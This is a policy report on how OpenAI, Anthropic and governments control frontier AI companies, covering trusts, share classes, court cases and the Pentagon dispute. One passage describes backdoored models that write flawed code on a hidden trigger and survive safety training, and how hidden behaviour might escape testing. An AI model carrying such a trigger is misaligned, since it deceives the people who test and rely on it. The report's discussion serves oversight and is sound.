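Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, asked a federal court to undo much of this structure. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

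The case depended on when the alleged breach took place, because Musk had three years to sue. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft's investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

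On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, and Musk promised to appeal. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place, but the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the question of whether a charity may change itself in this way remains unsettled. The trial made public some facts that OpenAI had not volunteered, including Kolter's account of the two delays.

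### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was a failed attempt to do so, and Kolter's testimony has since provided two smaller examples. Lévesque (2026) argues more broadly in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal form.

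The small number of known interventions does not show whether the committee's oversight works. The committee may seldom act because staff expect it to reject risky models and fix them first, or because it simply trusts the company. Outsiders could tell which only from records of what the committee asked and what changed as a result, but Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, told Stokel-Walker that such companies are "not required to make very much public".

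The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His account fits poorly with an agreement that makes a committee of the nonprofit the final authority on safety.

Defenders can point out that the attorneys general obtained much more than OpenAI first offered. Jennings argues that the commitments give safety priority throughout OpenAI. Even the campaigners, in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. Shared directors also have the advantage of seeing the company's plans early, whereas the outside directors of 2023 sometimes learned of important events from the news.

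In November 2026 OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the AI testing group METR, would assess its models and monitoring from inside the company. This should produce better evidence than the company's own assurances, but the assessors cannot halt a release.

### Proposals for a stronger nonprofit

In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain, recommends appointing more independent directors with safety expertise and giving the committee a staff. A majority of the Foundation's 11 directors would be independent of the company if six had no seat on its board and no business with it. Some directors who sit on both boards could stay to keep the Foundation informed. The Foundation should also have its own lawyers and technical staff, which it can easily afford.

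The committee should publish its decisions, including each delay, the reason for it and what the company changed. Until the company has fixed a problem, the committee could hold back details that would help hackers. Not For Private Gain also calls on OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety and security decision and how the committee learns of incidents. A fixed deadline for reporting serious incidents to the committee would be even more useful, because the Hugging Face attack followed weeks of warning signs.

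The committee's powers need firmer legal protection. Its approval right depends on a contract between two organisations with mostly the same directors, who could agree to weaken it after notifying the attorneys general. The right would be harder to remove if it were in the company's charter and any change required the attorneys general's consent. The same protection should apply to the Class N shares, which the Foundation's board can currently give up.

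OpenAI should make these changes before it sells shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and its finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would then know when they buy that the committee can delay a product, and would have less reason to complain when it does. Altman has also suggested a 5% stake for the US government, according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026). OpenAI should confirm that this stake would not come out of the Foundation's shares.

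## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public investors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Its public shareholders have almost no say in running the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Seven founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

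Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, is a public benefit corporation. It has never been a charity, so no attorney general has an agreement with it like the ones that bind the OpenAI Foundation. The trust is the main outside check on its managers.

### Who the trustees are

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, which gives directors a reason to put profit first. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who would also weigh the public's interests when a decision had effects far beyond the company. It therefore created a special share class, Class T, for the trust to hold.

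*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes its original timetable. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the board has since grown to seven directors, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

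Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic shares directly. A trustee who did could lose money by supporting a delay to a profitable model. Trustees can still have an indirect financial interest, for example through a pension fund that owns shares.

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic went public. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs the think tank CNAS. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first trustees.

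The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely.

The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who joined in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no evidence that he acted improperly as a trustee. But a trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the ban on holding shares doesn't remove that incentive.

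### The board before the flotation

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out from the company's charter who had elected each director shortly before the flotation. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

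The trust's fourth board seat had been empty since May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the two groups had split over a risky model, his side would have won. With a fourth appointee, the trust's directors could have won 4–3.

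The trustees had the power to fill the seat but had left it empty for five months. It was still vacant in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

### Five classes of share

Anthropic described its new structure in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and other investors | one per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | yes |
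| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires | yes |
| F | the founders' holding company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T | the trust (one share) | elects and removes four directors | no |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | a few specified matters | no |

Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Their holding company, Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to cast the whole 50.1% (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, those votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Ben Mann is not a member, although he has been at Anthropic since its founding and the company still calls him a co-founder.

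Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the founders' combined 1.68 billion shares are roughly 10%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them, but they would still have 50.1% of the general vote.

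This control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Until then the remaining members decide by majority, so if only three were left, two people could control the vote. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), the founders may also name successors in a confidential, ranked list. Shareholders therefore can't know who might take a founder's place.

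When the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that companies once commonly used such staggered terms to deter hostile takeovers. On a seven-seat board, even a buyer who won every contest would need two elections to gain a majority.

The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had any. The IPO also ended the preferred investors' right to elect a director, and the founders' share now carries the right to fill that seat.

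### Who would win a vote

The trust normally elects four of the directors and the founders elect the other three. If the trust picks someone for one of its four seats, known as the "designated" seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网. The trust can therefore freely fill only three seats, the same number as the founders. In a dispute between the two groups, the designated director would have the deciding vote.

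Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee and can help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that power.

The board can dismiss the chief executive, so four directors could remove Dario Amodei. The founders could keep him on the board but could not reinstate him as chief executive. The directors would then have to keep the staff from leaving with him, as OpenAI's board had to in 2023.

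Selling the company would require agreement between the trust's directors and the founders. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders with a majority of the votes. The trust's directors could block a sale at the board if they voted together, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. Public shareholders could neither force nor prevent a sale unless the founders were deadlocked. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes.

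Who could change the trust is less clear. The charter in force before the flotation required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one. According to a paper cited by Fortune (2026), a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Stokel-Walker reports that changes now need substantial agreement from several parties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them.

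The founders' power to change the trust depends on the exact threshold. If a change took two-thirds of the general vote, for example, the founders would need only a third of the Class A votes on top of their own. If it also took the trustees' consent, the founders could not make the change without it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such a decision to the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. A 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to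 inform the board and the trust before going ahead.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Nothing in the prospectus indicates that it has a veto like that of OpenAI's safety committee. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But loops found only a right to advance notice in the charter, and presumes that the trust would have to act through its directors. If so, the trustees could stop a release only by persuading or replacing their directors, which may take longer than the release.

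### What Amazon and Google own

Zinner reports, citing the final prospectus, that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the flotation and Google owned 13.4%. Both percentages would be slightly lower if the banks running the sale bought the extra shares available to them. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, the stakes would be worth roughly $220 billion and $200 billion.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. The shares usually turn into voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The two companies could therefore pass on votes that they cannot use themselves, but the buyers would still share the same 49.9%.

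Their influence comes mostly from contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets and that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. That cap presumably uses a different measure from the 14.6% in the final prospectus.

Google bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the flotation. The purchase counted towards funding Google had already promised and left $10 billion of it available. Six other companies took part in the $26 billion sale: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. All of them received non-voting shares. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it.

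A supplier with such a contract can put pressure on Anthropic without holding any votes. Zinner notes that the contracts cover what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent, but finds no proof that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

### Founder control at other AI companies

Founders control several of Anthropic's competitors too. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, because most of his shares have ten votes each. Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity at SpaceX, according to figures reported in 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Zuckerberg can replace Meta's entire board if it opposes him. Anthropic's founders can directly replace only three of seven directors, and only if four founders agree. The trust therefore allows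 Anthropic's board to overrule the founders and keep its seats.

### Protection from investors, or from everyone

The case for this structure is that some safety decisions will be very expensive. A company might have to delay its best model while a competitor takes its customers, and investors who could dismiss the board would have a strong reason to stop the delay. OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return within a day of his firing in 2023. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also protects directors from lawsuits by shareholders who think the board gave up too much profit for safety.

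Anthropic has already made one expensive choice of this kind, when it refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude in its dispute with the Pentagon. It did so before its founders had any extra votes, so the episode does not show that the founders needed them. But its investors then were mostly private funds and business partners that had invested knowing its mission, and shareholders on a stock exchange may be less patient.

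Critics object that the structure also protects the founders from everyone else. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and public shareholders cannot act if that turns out to be wrong. The trust could restrain the founders, but Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors.

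The trustees' expertise is another concern. Anthropic says it wants trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz therefore describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience managing a financial crisis could help in an emergency, but the trustees would depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model was.

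Anthropic would face commercial pressure even without pressure from shareholders. It has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026. It needs fast-growing revenue to pay for them. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The founders may believe in their mission and still conclude that slowing down would defeat it.

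Employees' vote on the designated director does not solve this problem, because many of them own shares. They would be voting against their own financial interests if they backed a trust that wanted to halt a profitable model. The vote does give them a formal role that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, when they had to threaten to resign.

The structure protects much better against investors than against the founders. No outside shareholder can take control while the founders' share exists. The trust can overrule the founders only if its seats are full, its appointees agree and the designated director sides with them.

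### Whether the trust has ever changed a decision

There is no public example of the trust changing a decision about a model. Its visible work has been choosing trustees and directors, although Anthropic, when it announced Bernanke's appointment, described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Its main criticism was that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. The trust has since gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which answers part of the criticism, but it has not openly used that majority against the company's managers.

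As with OpenAI's safety committee, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the trust does nothing. Kolter revealed OpenAI's two delays only in court, and Anthropic's trustees have not had to testify. They might have questioned the release of Claude Fable 5, for example, without the public knowing.

### Making the trust a stronger check

loops called in early October for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which sets the trustees' powers, and a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors they can choose. Both were secret at the time. Summaries in a prospectus are not enough, because a single clause on who may amend the trust could decide whether its other powers matter. The full texts should be public, along with any later amendments.

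The trust should have a deadline for filling its empty board seats, perhaps 60 days, and the chief executive should not break ties while one of those seats is vacant. The trust would then no longer lose its majority if it was slow to find a suitable director.

Anthropic should also write down who can stop a release. The simplest change would be to give the safety and risk committee a veto over releasing or internally using the most dangerous models. Like OpenAI's committee, it would need its own staff and a duty to publish its decisions.

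Finally, trustees should have to wait two or three years after leaving the trust before working for Anthropic. This would make it harder to recruit people who hope for a career in AI, but the trust has only five seats to fill, so it can be selective.

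## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how its models are used

A developer can limit how customers use its model through terms of use, the conditions they accept to get access. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Two courts have since issued opposite rulings on this.

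### From a contract to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited the two uses now in dispute. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

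That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Two incidents added to the mistrust. In December Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could phone them if it needed an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, later described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working.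 Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation, and the government has produced no evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

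The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal decision on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

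### Two laws and what they forbid

Hegseth used two laws that Congress had written mainly to counter sabotage and espionage. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because, as Mayer Brown explained, each law has its own process for court challenges.

| Law | Risk it covers | Court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | federal district court in California | set aside on 27 August 2026 |
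| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product | D.C. Circuit appeals court | upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

A designation under § 3252 keeps a supplier's products out of the military's most sensitive computer systems, even if they come through another contractor. It does not apply to other agencies. The designation under the 2018 law stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk. So an aircraft maker could still use Claude to design an airliner, but not to write software for a fighter jet.

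Hegseth's post went much further than either law. Read literally, it would have barred Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting computing power to Anthropic, because all three also work for the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban. Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, together with Trump's order and the § 3252 designation. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

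### The California ruling

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Lin found the motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

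The government's conduct also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Michael kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it an unacceptable threat. By April officials were discussing how to use Claude Mythos Preview.

Lin also found that Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations before the government acted, so it could not correct the memo's central claim that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Lin read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found that Hegseth had failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment that Pentagon rules required from the intelligence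 under secretary. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

### The appeals court and the dissent

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

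Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September ruling, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it at length. Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also held that the Pentagon could break with Anthropic completely instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude, and that any failure to give notice had done no harm, since Anthropic later saw the evidence, replied to it and lost. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

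Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in the law alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree less about the law than the results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, which is narrower than the 2018 law. They disagree more about the motive for the designation. The timing does not reveal the motive, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he threatened the designation to change the contract. But a wish for different contract terms does not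 explain why he tried to stop private companies from trading with Anthropic at all.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record describes different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

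### How a developer influences a model it has delivered

Most customers use a model over the internet, on computers that the developer controls or rents. The Pentagon and its contractors run Claude Gov on their own systems, which leaves Anthropic with much less control.

| Means of control | Model used over the internet | Copy on the customer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | shapes what the model will refuse | the same, but fixed for that copy |
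| Live filters | developer can block a request | only if the customer runs them |
| New versions | developer can replace the model | customer decides whether to install one |
| Cutting off access | possible at any time | developer can only withhold the next version |
| Terms of use | developer can check activity and close accounts | developer must rely on reports and the courts |

Refusals can cause unintended problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A health agency studying dangerous diseases can easily ask questions that a filter designed for the public would flag as suspicious.

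Claude Gov has a safeguard that scores the risk of each request, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the requests or the scores. Anthropic also can't change the model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance therefore relied only on the Pentagon keeping its promise, and Anthropic might never have known if the Pentagon had broken it.

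The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's influence over new versions was a security risk, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This part of the majority's reasoning is sound, because although a delivered copy keeps working, better models may replace it within months, and only the developer can supply a newer version.

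It is less clear whether the Pentagon could detect a secret change. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each version before using it, and the government gave Lin no evidence that the tests were inadequate. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

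However, every developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Anthropic differed only in openly saying which uses it opposed. That gives it a known motive to train a model to refuse those uses, but a company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and say nothing. The risk justifies testing every supplier's models thoroughly, but it is a weak reason to exclude the one that disclosed its objections.

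The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by obtaining the weights along with the right and the means to retrain them, or by adapting an open-weight model. It could then change what the model refuses without asking anyone. But it would need its own chips and researchers, and it would still fall behind if the original developer stopped supplying new versions.

### Compelling a developer, or stopping it

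While a designation only excludes a company, the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, can force one to sell. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before any others. Trump used the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, and Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers relied on it.

Hegseth never invoked the act, so nobody knows whether it could have made Anthropic drop its two restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were usual terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could have replied that national defence overrides a seller's preferences, or it could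 have changed the rules. Even a successful order would have bound only the company, not its researchers, who could have resigned.

Anthropic has proposed a different rule for when the government wants to stop a model. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, officials could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety campaigners called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

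The dispute with the Pentagon shows why a developer would want a judge involved. Officials wrote the case against Anthropic after Hegseth had announced the result, and the June order on Claude Fable 5 took effect before Anthropic could contest it. But it would be hard for officials to prove that a danger is "imminent" when it may be uncertain until someone exploits it, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. A better rule would let officials impose a short suspension at once and require them to justify it to a judge within days, with a lower standard of proof than for a permanent ban.

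### Who should decide on military use

Hegseth's main argument was the democratic one that voters choose the president, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, adds that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of essential technology creates uncertainty for the military. A commander can't plan an operation around software if its maker may object. Another company could also set worse limits than Anthropic's, such as refusing to help defend an ally because it wanted to sell to the attacker.

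Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's case for limits is partly technical, since a manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product will fail. That argument is strong for autonomous weapons today but will weaken as models become more reliable. On surveillance, Anthropic argues that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. If so, a standard of "all lawful uses" is a weak protection, because the executive branch interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to sue.

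Limits set by a company are also a weak check, because a competitor can supply the military instead. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

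Anthropic's refusal therefore deprived the Pentagon of one supplier but did not prevent either use of AI. It made the two questions public, which a quiet contract would not have done. The designation may discourage other companies from doing the same. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that every company that depends on federal contracts now knows it could be next if it takes a public stand.

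### Proposals for military contracts

Congress should decide both questions itself. It could require a human to authorise lethal attacks by AI systems, with defined exceptions such as shooting down incoming missiles. It could also require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to build profiles of Americans from bulk data. These laws would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and company executives would no longer have to set the limits.

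Contracts could deal with the military's fear of losing its software. A supplier should disclose any refusals it has trained into a model, promise not to withdraw a delivered version during the contract, and give perhaps a year's notice before it stops supplying new ones. Independent testers should check each version for hidden behaviour. Buying from several providers would also make any one company's refusal less disruptive.

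Congress should also amend the 2018 law so that openly refusing a contract term does not count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, but it could no longer use the refusal as grounds to keep that company's products out of other contractors' defence work.

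## Government and philanthropic stakes in AI companies

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to use a contract to change the company's conduct. A government can also become a part-owner of a company. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the US government bought stakes in 40 companies in a little over a year, in industries from chips to nuclear energy. The government has not announced a stake in a leading AI developer, but in 2026 a left-wing senator and a Republican president both took up the idea.

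### What is agreed and what is only talk

| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | Size of stake | Say over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | introduced in June 2026, not passed | 50% of each large AI company | votes and board seats |
| OpenAI | talks reported, no deal announced | about 5% | unknown |
| Other AI developers | reported as a possibility | perhaps 5% each | unknown |
| Intel | completed in August 2025 | 9.9% | no board seat, limited use of votes |
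| US Steel | in force since June 2025 | none | one director and a list of vetoes |

*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the White House had been discussing a government stake in the company for more than a year when President Trump confirmed the talks in June. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution."

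The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI could give the US government a 5% stake. The shares would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, and Congress might have to approve the plan (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Microsoft and Meta have reportedly shown little interest in giving up shares, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Sam Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that he might also want Trump's goodwill or government contracts.

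### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each would have to issue new shares until the government held half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor who had owned 10% would be left with 5%.

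Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Sanders's proposal as a one-time tax that is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But a company would also owe the government matching shares whenever it issued new ones, including to employees. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

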